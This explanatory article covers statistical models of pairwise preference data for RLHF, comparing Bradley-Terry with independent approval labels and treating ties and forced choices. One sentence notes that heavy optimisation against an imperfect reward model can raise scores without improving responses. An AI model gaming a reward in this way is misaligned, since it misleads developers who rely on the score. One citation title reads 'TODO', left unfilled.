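# Modelling pairwise preference feedback: one preference variable per pair or an independent label per response

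## What is pairwise preference feedback, and why does it need a model?

To give pairwise preference feedback, a person compares two outputs that a generative model (a system that produces text, images or video) made for the same request, and picks the better one. Companies that build chatbots collect many of these judgments and use them to train their systems to produce outputs that people like. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

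The judgments come without numbers, and people often disagree. A developer who wants to learn from them therefore needs a statistical model, meaning an assumption about how the judgments arise. The standard model treats the winner of each comparison as a single random variable. An alternative gives each response its own label, approved or not approved. The two models can lead to different trained systems from the same data.

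### One comparison from start to finish

A language model writes two responses to the prompt "Explain to a six-year-old why the sky is blue." Response A talks about sunlight bouncing around in the air, and response B names Rayleigh scattering and gives a formula. An annotator, often a paid contractor with written guidelines, reads both and picks A. This adds one row to the database, containing the prompt, the winner A and the loser B. If the rules don't allow the annotator to declare a tie, the comparison is a forced choice. The row doesn't show how much better A was, or whether A was any good.

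*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI used a faster version of this procedure for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors ranked four to nine responses at a time. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 comparisons. The contractors who produced the training data agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

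That level of agreement is one reason to use a probabilistic model, since a rule with a single correct winner for every pair cannot fit the judgments of people who disagree on more than a quarter of them. The developer also needs a model to score the chatbot's future responses, which nobody has compared.

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and scores the response with one number, the reward. Developers usually build it from a language model by replacing the final layer, which normally produces probabilities for the next word, with one that outputs the reward.

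The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N, which samples N responses to a prompt, scores each one, and returns the one with the highest reward. This leaves the language model unchanged. In reinforcement learning, the language model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. InstructGPT's training also subtracted a penalty that grew as the language model drifted from its starting point, because heavy optimisation against an imperfect reward model can raise the score without improving the responses.

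### The Bradley-Terry model

The sigmoid function turns any number into a probability:

sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

It equals 0.5 at z = 0 and about 0.82 at z = 1.5, and it approaches 1 as z grows. The logit reverses it: logit(p) = log(p/(1 − p)), the natural logarithm of the odds. The Bradley-Terry model applies the sigmoid to a difference between two rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

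An older, equivalent form gives each item a positive strength, e^r, and sets the probability that A wins to A's share of the total strength, e^r(A)/(e^r(A) + e^r(B)). In both forms, the difference in reward is the log odds that A wins. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the probability that one beats the other. On the usual Elo scale, one unit of reward corresponds to about 174 points.

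To fit the model, developers use the likelihood, which is the probability that a model with particular parameter values assigns to the data people actually recorded. Maximum likelihood means choosing the parameter values that make this probability as large as possible. If the comparisons are independent, the likelihood of the whole dataset is a product with one factor per comparison. Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum, and each comparison contributes one term:

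loss = −log sigmoid(r_winner − r_loser)

Suppose the reward model gives response A a reward of 2.0 and response B a reward of 0.5, and the annotator picks A. The difference between the chosen response's reward and the other's is 1.5, so the predicted probability of that choice is 0.82 and the loss is −log 0.82, or about 0.20. If the annotator had picked B, the difference would have been −1.5, the predicted probability 0.18 and the loss about 1.70. If the two rewards are equal, the loss is 0.69 whichever response the annotator picks.

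Each training step raises the winner's reward and lowers the loser's. The gradient on each reward has magnitude 1 − sigmoid(r_winner − r_loser), which is 0.18 if A wins and 0.82 if B does, so the rewards change most when the result is surprising. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, describes this procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. Conveniently, annotators never have to give an absolute score, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also points out.

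The independence assumption often holds only roughly. The InstructGPT team found that comparisons from one ranking were strongly correlated, and that shuffling them into one dataset made the reward model overfit after a single pass, so they fed in all the pairs from a prompt together. The basic loss is still in use, and Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes Bradley-Terry models as the tool behind most preference tuning.

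### Where the formula comes from

The sigmoid can be derived from a psychological model of how people compare things. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed that a person comparing two things perceives the value of each with some random error and picks whichever seems greater. Thurstone assumed the errors followed a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. If they instead follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided curve with a longer tail on the right, the result is exactly the Bradley-Terry model.

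We assume the perceived value of each response is its reward plus independent standard Gumbel noise, for which P(noise ≤ x) = exp(−e^(−x)). We define a = e^(r(A)) and b = e^(r(B)).

1. The probability that B's perceived value falls below x is exp(−b e^(−x)).
2. The probability density of A's perceived value at x is a e^(−x) exp(−a e^(−x)).
3. A wins if B's value falls below A's. Multiplying the two expressions and integrating over all x gives P(A wins) = ∫ a e^(−x) exp(−(a + b) e^(−x)) dx.
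4. Substituting u = e^(−x) turns this into the integral of a e^(−(a + b)u) from zero to infinity, which equals a/(a + b).
5. Dividing top and bottom by a gives 1/(1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))), the sigmoid of the reward difference.

Each response has its own noise here, but the annotator reports only the winner. The formula also follows from a weaker assumption than Gumbel noise on each response. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives it by assuming that the difference between the two scores follows a logistic distribution, which is the distribution of the difference between two independent Gumbel errors of equal spread.

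*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) recounts a 1967 argument about whether to assume Gumbel or Gaussian noise. If a sensation is the average of many small stimuli, its distribution tends to a Gaussian, and if it is the largest of them, its distribution is typically a Gumbel. In practice the choice matters little because the two fitted models are usually very similar. For the pair above, Gaussian noise with the same spread gives A a 0.80 chance of winning instead of 0.82.

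The mathematician Ernst Zermelo worked out the formula in the late 1920s to rate chess players. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952, and statisticians have since applied it to wines, academic journals and college sports. By the early 2010s, machine learning researchers were learning rewards from human ratings and rankings. In one early system, TAMER, people scored an agent's actions directly instead of comparing them.

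In 2017, Christiano and colleagues brought Bradley-Terry reward learning to deep reinforcement learning. Contractors compared pairs of one- to two-second clips of simulated robots or Atari games, typically taking three to five seconds per pair. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. Researchers began applying the method to language models in 2019, and InstructGPT followed in 2022.

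### The arbitrary constant

Add 10 to both rewards in the example, so that A has 12.0 and B has 10.5. The difference is still 1.5, and the predicted probability and the loss stay the same. In general,

(r(A) + c) − (r(B) + c) = r(A) − r(B)

for any constant c. Annotators compare only responses to the same prompt, so c can even differ from one prompt to the next, and more comparisons of this kind will never pin it down. Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, gives the human version of the problem: two people can express identical preferences although one of them likes every item and the other dislikes them all.

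Users of the model choose the zero point of the scores by convention. Statisticians commonly make the scores sum to zero or fix one item's score at zero. Christiano and colleagues rescaled their rewards to have an average of zero and a fixed spread, and the InstructGPT team shifted theirs so that responses written by the labelers averaged zero. Best-of-N works the same under any of these conventions, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change the ranking of responses to a prompt. The constant does matter to anyone who wants to read a reward as a measure of quality.

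### Why the assumed process matters

An alternative, the independent-label model, gives each response in the pair its own label, 1 if the annotator approves of it and 0 if not. The two labels are modelled as independent draws, each with its own approval probability. An annotator can then approve of both responses or of neither. A single preference variable that records only the winner cannot represent these cases.

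A database row recording that A beat B fits either account, so the data format does not settle which model to use, but the choice still matters. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) treats reward learning as density estimation, the task of recovering a probability distribution from samples. It assumes that an annotator has an implicit distribution p over responses and picks A over B with probability p(A)/(p(A) + p(B)), which is the Bradley-Terry model with reward r = log p. The paper proves that, if every pair has some chance of coming up, the loss is minimized when the reward equals log p plus a constant. In a simulation with 32,768 comparisons, the trained reward model recovered the distribution.

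The guarantee holds only if annotators choose in the way the model assumes. To show what happens otherwise, Dumoulin and colleagues simulated two coffee drinkers, one who loves iced coffee and one who loves hot. A randomly chosen drinker judged each pair of coffees, and the dataset did not record which one. A model fitted as though there were a single annotator learned to serve lukewarm coffee, which neither drinker likes, because each of them still prefers it to the other's favourite and so chooses it in some comparisons.

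They then repeated the exercise with sentences. When one simulated annotator preferred short sentences and another preferred long ones, the fitted language model produced many medium-length sentences. When a single annotator liked both short and long sentences, the fitted model learned to write both. The overall mix of tastes was the same in both cases, so the models learned different things only because a different process turned those tastes into choices.

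These annotators were synthetic, so the experiments show how the failure works but not how often it happens with real people. Dumoulin and colleagues call the right assumption about annotators essentially an empirical question. There are good reasons to doubt that the standard assumption holds exactly. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists differences between annotators and circular preferences among its known violations, and *From Approximation to Emergence* adds fatigue and the wording of the task instructions. Christiano and colleagues had already adjusted the formula in 2017 by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted chance of any win at 95%, however large the difference in reward.

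### Two meanings of "pointwise"

The field's terms make it easy to confuse the two models. "Pointwise reward model" often means only that the network reads one response at a time. Such a network may still be trained on comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss, although the name suggests a model of separate approval labels.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a report on Meta's social chatbots, describes two preference models trained on the same kind of data, a recorded winner for each pair. The "pointwise" model scores each response alone, while the "pairwise" model reads both responses together and predicts the winner. The report also describes separate classifiers trained on signals from real users, including one that predicts whether a user will give a response a thumbs-up. That classifier is pointwise in its training data as well as its scoring, because each response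 has its own label.

| Model | What the network reads | What the training data record | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pointwise" preference model | One response at a time | The winner of a pair | −log sigmoid(r_winner − r_loser) |
| "Pairwise" preference model | Both responses together | The winner of a pair | −log of the probability given to the actual winner |
| Thumbs-up classifier | One response at a time | Whether the user reacted to that response | −log of the probability given to the actual reaction |

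Lambert describes another model of the thumbs-up type, the outcome reward model, which learns from problem solutions individually labelled correct or incorrect. You can reliably tell which description a paper uses from its loss. If the loss contains a difference between two rewards, the paper is modelling a preference, even if the network never sees two responses at once.

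## What outcomes does each model allow for one pair, and when do the two agree?

A preference variable has two possible values for a pair, while two approval labels have four possible combinations. Let p_A and p_B be the approval probabilities of responses A and B. Under the independent-label model, the probability of each combination is the product of the probabilities of its two labels.

| Outcome | Labels of A and B | Probability under independent labels | Value of the preference variable |
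|---|---|---|---|
| Only A approved | 1 and 0 | p_A(1 − p_B) | A preferred |
| Only B approved | 0 and 1 | (1 − p_A)p_B | B preferred |
| Both approved | 1 and 1 | p_A p_B | None |
| Neither approved | 0 and 0 | (1 − p_A)(1 − p_B) | None |

One number, the probability that A wins, fully describes the preference variable. Independent labels need two, p_A and p_B. An unrestricted distribution over the four outcomes would need three, since the probabilities must add up to 1. Independence removes one of the three by requiring that P(both) × P(neither) = P(only A) × P(only B).

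A pair is discordant if the annotator approves of exactly one response, and concordant if the annotator approves of both or neither. Only the discordant outcomes correspond to values of the preference variable, so the two models can be compared directly on discordant pairs.

### The two models on discordant pairs

Suppose a developer keeps only the discordant pairs and counts how often A is the approved response. Let a = logit(p_A) and b = logit(p_B), so the odds of approval are p_A/(1 − p_A) = e^a for A and p_B/(1 − p_B) = e^b for B.

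1. The annotator approves of A alone with probability p_A(1 − p_B), and of B alone with probability (1 − p_A)p_B.
2. Given that the pair is discordant, the probability that A is the approved response is p_A(1 − p_B) / [p_A(1 − p_B) + (1 − p_A)p_B].
3. Dividing top and bottom by (1 − p_A)(1 − p_B) turns each product into odds and leaves e^a/(e^a + e^b).
4. Dividing top and bottom by e^a gives 1/(1 + e^(−(a − b))), which is sigmoid(a − b).

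This is exactly the Bradley-Terry formula, with each response's reward equal to the logit of its approval probability. The Bradley-Terry model is therefore the independent-label model restricted to discordant pairs. This holds for any approval probabilities strictly between 0 and 1.

The approval probabilities determine the preference, but different approval probabilities can give the same preference. Adding the same constant to every Bradley-Terry reward leaves the preferences unchanged, whereas the logit of an approval probability has a fixed zero point, at which the annotator approves half the time.

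### Two pairs with the same preference

The table compares a strong pair, in which the annotator usually approves of each response, with a weak pair, in which the annotator usually doesn't.

| | Strong pair | Weak pair |
|---|---|---|
| Approval probabilities of A and B | 0.8 and 0.6 | 0.4 and 0.2 |
| Logits a and b | 1.39 and 0.41 | −0.41 and −1.39 |
| Only A approved | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Only B approved | 0.12 | 0.12 |
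| Both approved | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| Neither approved | 0.08 | 0.48 |
| Discordant | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| A's share of discordant pairs | 0.727 | 0.727 |

If annotators judged each pair 1,000 times and the developer kept only the discordant judgments, each dataset would contain about 440 rows, with A winning about 320 of them. No analysis of those rows could distinguish the two pairs, even though showing A would please the annotator 80% of the time in the strong pair and 40% in the weak one.

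The weak pair's logits are the strong pair's logits minus 1.79. Subtracting the same constant from both logits doesn't change the preference probability in the Bradley-Terry model, but under independent labels this shift swaps the probabilities of "both" and "neither".

The two pairs have the same discordance rate only because their approval probabilities are symmetric about 0.5. Adding 3 to both logits of the strong pair raises its approval probabilities to 0.988 and 0.968. A is still the approved response in 72.7% of discordant pairs, but only 4.4% of pairs are now discordant. With this gap between the logits, discordance peaks at 53%, when the approval probabilities are 0.62 and 0.38.

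Under independence, the ratio of "both" to "neither" does separate the strong pair from the weak one, because it equals e^(a+b), which is 6 for the strong pair and 1/6 for the weak pair. The discordant outcomes give a − b and the concordant ones give a + b, so the developer can work out a and b separately if the annotator reports all four outcomes.

### The Rasch model and Andrich's result

The link between the two models comes from the theory of mental tests. The Danish statistician Georg Rasch wanted to measure people's abilities without making assumptions about the population they came from. Rasch (1961), in *On General Laws and the Meaning of Measurement in Psychology*, gave each person one number and each test question another, and assumed that a person's answers to different questions are independent. In today's usual notation,

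P(correct answer) = sigmoid(ability − difficulty)

A person whose ability equals the difficulty of a question answers it correctly half the time.

If two candidates answer the same question and exactly one gets it right, the probability that it was the first candidate is the sigmoid of the difference between their abilities, as Hamilton and colleagues show in their survey. The difficulty of the question cancels because, in step 3 of the derivation above, a difficulty d would multiply both e^a and e^b by e^(−d), leaving their ratio unchanged. If the candidates are responses and the question is an annotator's standard for approval, the strictness of that standard cancels in the same way.

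Hamilton and colleagues credit the link with the Bradley-Terry model to the psychometrician David Andrich. Andrich (1978), in *Relationships Between the Thurstone and Rasch Approaches to Item Scaling*, compared two ways of placing attitude statements on a scale. Researchers could show people two statements and ask which one expressed more of the attitude, as Thurstone did, or ask them separately whether they agreed with each statement. Andrich pointed out that two identical answers give no information about the difference between the statements. When the answers differ, the probability that the person agreed with one particular statement and not the other has the same formula as a paired comparison with logistic noise. He cited Rasch's 1960 book for the algebra and connected it to Thurstone's method himself.

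Andrich also cited some evidence that the two methods agree in practice. Wainer, Fairbank and Hough had asked people in four communities to respond separately to descriptions of events that force changes in a person's life, and found 51 items that fitted the Rasch model. They then gave five of these to two groups of students as paired comparisons. The scale values from the two methods matched once the researchers had adjusted the zero point and the unit of measurement. This match is looser than the derivation predicts, since the derivation allows only the zero point to differ, and it was tested on only five items.

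Jansen (1984), in *Relationships between the Thurstone, Coombs, and Rasch approaches to item scaling*, objected that the equivalence rests on an unstated assumption about the respondents. Jansen considered the assumption too restrictive to be realistic and tentatively proposed a different paired-comparison counterpart to the Rasch model. The objection does not affect the formula for discordant labels, which follows from algebra. It is less clear that people who must choose between two things behave like people who label each one and report only the discordant results.

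### What happens to concordant pairs in a forced choice

The derivation discards concordant pairs, but an annotator making a forced choice has to name a winner even after liking both responses or neither. Let q be the probability that A wins when the pair is concordant. For the strong pair,

P(A wins) = 0.32 + 0.56q

This equals 0.727 only if q is also 0.727. More generally, forced choices follow sigmoid(a − b) only if annotators choose each response in the same proportion for concordant pairs as for discordant ones.

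They might instead pick at random. With a fair coin, q is 0.5 and A wins the strong pair 60% of the time. The general formula is

P(A wins) = (1 + p_A − p_B)/2

*Lipschitz Dueling Bandits over Continuous Action Spaces* (2026) derives this formula in a proof about algorithms that learn only which of two options won. The proof simulates each contest by drawing an independent 0 or 1 for each option and flipping a coin if they match. The win probability then depends on the difference between the approval probabilities, whereas the Bradley-Terry probability depends on the difference between their logits.

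The two models disagree more as discordant pairs become rarer. For the responses with approval probabilities of 0.988 and 0.968, coin flips decide almost every comparison, so A wins 51% of the time instead of 72.7%.

The problem cannot be detected from a single pair's results, because any win probability can be matched by some difference in reward. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the coin-flip results for the strong pair would give A a lead of 0.41, which reproduces the 60% but is less than half of the true difference between the logits, 0.98.

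Another way of settling concordant pairs does preserve the agreement. Hamilton and colleagues describe a sudden-death contest in which two teams attempt the same task in rounds, each succeeding with its own fixed probability, until one team succeeds and the other fails. The equivalent for an annotator would be to judge both responses afresh after every concordant result. In the strong pair, each round has a 0.32 chance of ending with A as the winner and a 0.56 chance of leading to another round, so

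P(A wins) = 0.32(1 + 0.56 + 0.56² + …) = 0.32/0.44 = 0.727

The strong pair takes 2.3 rounds on average. The pair with approval probabilities of 0.988 and 0.968 would take about 23, so people probably don't compare two excellent responses by sudden death.

### Building pairs that fit the Bradley-Terry model

A developer who has separate labels can construct comparisons on which the two models agree exactly. Yang and Ma (2024) do this with test answers in *Random pairing MLE for estimation of item parameters in Rasch model*. They randomly pair each person's answers, discard the pairs in which both answers are right or both are wrong, and fit a Bradley-Terry model to the rest. Under the Rasch model, the remaining comparisons follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, with no term for the person's ability. Yang and Ma use each answer in at most one pair, which keeps the comparisons independent.

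The developer can also draw the winners and losers from separate pools. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, consider a dataset in which, for each prompt, the winner comes from one distribution, p+, and the loser comes independently from another, p−. They prove that the preferences in such a dataset fit the Bradley-Terry model with reward

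r(y) = log(p+(y)/p−(y))

for each response y. They also prove a converse: for any preferences that fit the Bradley-Terry model, some process of this kind would produce them. The converse doesn't mean that real annotators work this way, but developers can sometimes arrange it, for example by using one system to write good responses and another to write bad ones.

This reward is closely related to the approval logit. Suppose a developer samples many responses to one prompt, collects a label for each, and then pairs a random approved response with a random rejected one. Let s(y) be the probability of sampling response y, p_y its approval probability, and m the overall approval rate for the prompt. Bayes' rule gives

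p+(y) = s(y)p_y/m

p−(y) = s(y)(1 − p_y)/(1 − m)

When one is divided by the other, s(y) cancels, and the reward becomes

r(y) = logit(p_y) − logit(m)

The reward is again the logit of the approval probability, shifted by a constant that depends on the prompt. A response that the annotator approves of 80% of the time would get a reward of 0 if the average response to that prompt did equally well.

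### The four outcomes as relative weights

A different way of writing the four probabilities makes it easier to see what happens when an outcome is missing. Dividing each one by the probability of "neither", (1 − p_A)(1 − p_B), gives four relative weights:

- neither: 1
- only A: e^a
- only B: e^b
- both: e^(a+b)

The probability of each outcome is its weight divided by the total weight. For the strong pair, the weights are 1, 4, 1.5 and 6, which add up to 12.5, so "only A" has probability 4/12.5 = 0.32.

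To remove an outcome, cross out its weight and divide the others by the new total.

| Outcomes that remain | Weights | Probability of A, strong pair | Probability of A, weak pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 1, e^a, e^b, e^(a+b) | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Without "both" | 1, e^a, e^b | 0.62 | 0.35 |
| Without "both" and "neither" | e^a, e^b | 0.727 | 0.727 |

Without "both", the annotator can choose A, B or "neither". The strong and weak pairs still look different, because the probability of "neither" is 0.15 for the strong pair and 0.52 for the weak one. The difference disappears only when "neither" is also removed, which leaves the older form of the Bradley-Terry model, with strengths e^a and e^b.

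The weight of 1 in p_A = e^a/(e^a + 1) can be read as a fixed opponent with a reward of 0, so approving of A is like A winning a Bradley-Terry contest against that opponent. Yang and Ma similarly describe the Rasch model as a Bradley-Terry model in which people compete only against test questions.

### When the two labels are not independent

Independence may fail because the same person judges both responses at the same time. Andrich quotes Thurstone's 1927 remark that someone in a generous mood who looks at two handwriting samples will tend to see both as a little better than usual. The two labels would then tend to match more often than independent labels would.

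The model can allow for this by multiplying the weight of "both" by e^t:

1, e^a, e^b, e^(a+b+t)

If t is positive, approval of one response makes approval of the other more likely, and if t is negative, it makes it less likely. Dai, Ding and Wahba (2012), in *Multivariate Bernoulli distribution*, use an equivalent formula and prove that the labels are independent exactly when t = 0. With a, b and t free to vary, the weights can represent any distribution that gives all four outcomes some chance of occurring. The value of t follows from the four probabilities:

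t = log[P(both)P(neither) / (P(only A)P(only B))]

The discordant outcomes still have weights e^a and e^b, so A's share of discordant pairs is sigmoid(a − b) whatever the value of t. However, a and b are no longer the logits of the overall, or marginal, approval probabilities. The number a is now the logit of the probability that the annotator approves of A given that they reject B. If they approve of B, the logit for A is a + t. Averaging over both cases gives

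logit(p_A) = a + log[(1 + e^(b+t))/(1 + e^b)]

The extra term is zero only when t = 0.

For example, we can combine equal numbers of judgments from the strong and weak pairs, as if a lenient and a strict annotator had each judged the same two responses. "Both" and "neither" then each have probability 0.28, while "only A" stays at 0.32 and "only B" at 0.12. A's share of discordant pairs is still 0.727. The overall approval probabilities are 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, and treating the labels as independent with these probabilities would give a share of 0.692. The dependence parameter t is 0.71, and a is 0.13, well below logit(0.6) = 0.41.

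Each annotator's labels in this example are independent, and the dependence appears only when the judgments are combined. Rasch made the same point about tests, where answers can be independent for a person of given ability but still strongly correlated across a population in which ability varies.

Approval probabilities alone therefore cannot determine the preference. If they are 0.8 for A and 0.6 for B, the probability that the annotator approves of both can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. At 0.4, the annotator never rejects both responses, and A wins two-thirds of the cases where only one is approved. At 0.6, the annotator approves of A whenever they approve of B, so A wins all of those cases. A developer needs to know how often the annotator approves of both responses to calculate A's actual share.

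## How should ties, and pairs that are both good or both bad, be modelled?

An annotator who finds two responses equally good has no winner to report. If the interface offers a "tie" button, the preference variable needs a third value, and the Bradley-Terry model needs a formula for the probability of a tie. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) starts its short history of such formulas with Glenn and David, who added ties to the Gaussian-noise version of the model in 1960. Rao and Kupper (1967) and Davidson (1970) then extended the Bradley-Terry model to include ties.

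### Adding a tie to the preference variable

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, recount how each pair of formulas came about. Rao and Kupper reasoned that some differences are too small for a judge to perceive. Let d = r(A) − r(B), and suppose the annotator perceives this difference with logistic noise. The annotator names a winner only if the perceived difference is larger than a threshold α, and otherwise declares a tie:

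P(A wins) = sigmoid(d − α)

P(B wins) = sigmoid(−d − α)

P(tie) = 1 − P(A wins) − P(B wins)

Many papers write κ for e^α, so the first line becomes e^r(A)/(e^r(A) + κe^r(B)). When α = 0, the probability of a tie is zero and the model reduces to Bradley-Terry.

Davidson started from two requirements. The odds of A winning rather than B should remain e^d, as in the Bradley-Terry model, and the probability of a tie should be proportional to the geometric mean of the two winning probabilities. If ν is the constant of proportionality, the three outcomes have these relative weights:

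- A wins: e^r(A)
- B wins: e^r(B)
- tie: ν e^((r(A) + r(B))/2)

Dividing all three by e^((r(A) + r(B))/2) gives

P(tie) = ν/(ν + e^(d/2) + e^(−d/2))

In both the Rao-Kupper and Davidson models, the tie probability depends on the rewards only through their difference, d. Two good responses therefore tie as often as two bad ones with the same difference. Ties are most likely at d = 0, where their probability is (κ − 1)/(κ + 1) for Rao-Kupper and ν/(ν + 2) for Davidson. Depending on κ or ν, either probability can take any value from 0 up to nearly 1.

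Davidson's model and the Rao-Kupper model predict different win rates among the votes that name a winner. For example, the reward difference could be 0.98, with each model's parameter set so that 56% of votes are ties, as for the strong pair in the previous section (approval probabilities 0.8 and 0.6). Davidson's model then gives A 72.7% of the remaining votes, the same as the Bradley-Terry model. Rao-Kupper gives A 83%, because its threshold turns narrow wins into ties, and B's wins are more often narrow than A's.

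### Ties under independent labels

If annotators approve or reject each response independently, a tie means they approved of both or neither. Let m = (a + b)/2 be the average of the two approval logits, and d = a − b their difference. The hyperbolic cosine, cosh(z) = (e^z + e^(−z))/2, keeps the algebra short.

1. "Neither" and "both" have relative weights of 1 and e^(a+b), which add up to 1 + e^(2m).
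2. "Only A" and "only B" have weights of e^a and e^b, which add up to e^m(e^(d/2) + e^(−d/2)).
3. Dividing both totals by 2e^m leaves cosh(m) for the ties and cosh(d/2) for the rest.

The tie probability is therefore

P(tie) = cosh(m)/(cosh(m) + cosh(d/2))

Multiplying top and bottom by 2 turns this into Davidson's formula with ν = 2cosh(m). Davidson's model normally uses one ν for a whole dataset, but here ν varies from pair to pair. It is smallest when m = 0 and grows as the pair becomes better or worse overall. It equals 2.9 for the strong pair and 49 for the pair with approval probabilities of 0.988 and 0.968, which ties 96% of the time.

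Since cosh(m) is never less than 1, ν is never less than 2. For two equally good responses, d = 0 and

P(tie) = cosh(m)/(cosh(m) + 1) ≥ 1/2

If each response gets an independent good-or-bad label, two equally good responses tie at least half the time. They tie exactly half the time if the annotator approves of each response 50% of the time, and more often at any other approval rate. At 80%, they tie 68% of the time.

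Developers can use this to test the independent-label model. If responses with equal approval probabilities tie in only 30% of votes, the votes did not come from independent labels, although the Rao-Kupper or Davidson model could still fit them. The test doesn't show why the independent-label model failed. Annotators might approve of both responses and still name the one they like more. They might also have opposite tastes. If half of them approve only of A and the other half only of B, each response has an approval probability of 0.5 but nobody declares a tie.

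### What a single tie button hides

The strong pair has m = 0.90, and the weak pair (approval probabilities 0.4 and 0.2) has m = −0.90. Because cosh(m) = cosh(−m), 1,000 judgments of either pair produce about 320 wins for A, 120 for B and 560 ties. A developer can work out from these counts that d is 0.98 and that m is either 0.90 or −0.90, but not which of the two it is. The developer therefore can't tell whether the annotators like these responses.

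Separate "both good" and "both bad" buttons distinguish the strong pair from the weak one, because the share of ties that are "both good" is sigmoid(a + b), which is 86% for the strong pair and 14% for the weak one.

The missing sign also affects training. Suppose a developer fits approval logits by maximum likelihood and the next vote is an undivided tie. The gradient on A's logit is

sigmoid(a + b) − p_A

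and the one on B's has p_B in place of p_A. If the current estimates match the strong pair, the gradients are +0.06 and +0.26, so both logits rise. If they match the weak pair, the gradients are −0.26 and −0.06, so both fall. An undivided tie thus reinforces whatever the reward model already predicted about the pair's overall quality. A "both good" vote raises both logits in either case, by more if the current estimates are low. Under Rao-Kupper or Davidson, a tie only pulls the two rewards together and leaves their average alone.

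Researchers sometimes lose the distinction between pairs that are both good and pairs that are both bad when they convert labels into comparisons. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) starts with a record of which questions each language model answered correctly, counts wins and ties for every pair of models, and fits Bradley-Terry, Rao-Kupper and Davidson to the counts. A question counts as a tie if both models answered it correctly or if both answered it incorrectly.

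### When annotators must pick a winner

If annotators making a forced choice toss a coin on concordant pairs, they choose A with probability 1/2 + (p_A − p_B)/2, as in the previous section, and a Bradley-Terry fit recovers at most half the true gap in logits. For a given true gap d, ties are rarest when m = 0. The approval probabilities then add up to 1, so P(A chosen) = p_A = sigmoid(d/2) and the fit recovers d/2. At any other m, ties are more common, so more choices are coin tosses and the fitted gap is smaller. The true gap is 0.98 in all three pairs below.

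| Approval probabilities | Ties | A chosen | Gap in the Bradley-Terry fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 and 0.38 | 47% | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| 0.8 and 0.6 | 56% | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| 0.988 and 0.968 | 96% | 0.51 | 0.04 |

The coin tosses don't reverse the order of two responses, because A still wins more than half the time whenever its approval probability is higher. The tosses matter more in reinforcement learning, where the developer weighs the reward against a penalty for drifting from the original model. Halving every gap in reward has the same effect as doubling that penalty.

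Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, prove a similar result for annotators who follow the Rao-Kupper model and toss a coin when denied a tie. With unlimited data, the Bradley-Terry fit gives a gap of

d + log[(2κ + (1 + κ²)e^(−d)) / (1 + κ² + 2κe^(−d))]

The second term always has the opposite sign to d, so the fit again understates the gap. The shortfall can't exceed log[(1 + κ²)/(2κ)], which is 0.96 for κ = 5. The fit therefore recovers almost all of a very large gap, whereas under independent labels it loses at least half. Both results assume the coin toss, and Liu and colleagues didn't measure whether annotators behave that way. People who like both responses may still lean towards the better one, in which case the fit would recover more of the gap.

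### Training on ties

In 2024, three groups added ties to direct preference optimization (DPO), a method from 2023 that trains a language model on comparisons without first building a separate reward model. DPO defines the reward of a response y through the language model's own probabilities:

r(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + constant

Here π(y) is the probability that the model in training assigns to y, π_ref(y) is the probability under a fixed starting model (the reference model), and β sets the penalty for moving away from it. The constant depends on the prompt and is impractical to compute, but it cancels in the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. DPO can therefore put this reward into the Bradley-Terry loss and train the language model directly.

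Guo, Yin and colleagues (2024) point out in *TODO* that Rao-Kupper suits DPO because it needs only the difference between two rewards, and that the same is true of Davidson's model. An independent-label model would need each response's logit separately, so the unknown constant in DPO's reward would not cancel.

Liu and colleagues simulated preference data with known rewards and picked winners at random for tied pairs. A Bradley-Terry reward model trained on these data had a slightly larger average error in its reward differences than a model trained on the ties, by 0.02 for κ = 2 and 0.04 for κ = 10. The researchers then used their formula to correct DPO on HH-RLHF, a dataset of forced choices between chatbot responses. With a 160-million-parameter model, the correction raised accuracy on test pairs from 53% to 60% at κ = 5. With a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the corrected version won 56%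 of decided comparisons against ordinary DPO when Llama 3 was the judge and 54% when Qwen2 was.

For the third experiment, they had no human-labelled dataset with ties, so they asked the same two language models whether the responses in each HH-RLHF pair were equally good. Out of more than 160,000 pairs, Llama marked 847 as tied and Qwen marked 3,553. Tie-aware DPO did better against ordinary DPO as the share of ties in the training data grew, and clearly won when every pair was a tie. The all-ties test favoured tie-aware DPO, because ordinary DPO had to learn to prefer one response over another that a judge considered equally good.

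Chen and colleagues built their ties from scores. For translation, a 7-billion-parameter model produced 32 translations of each sentence, and an automatic metric rated them. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest ratings formed a tied pair. For summarisation, they trained a model with DPO and then treated the pair with the smallest reward difference for each prompt as a tie.

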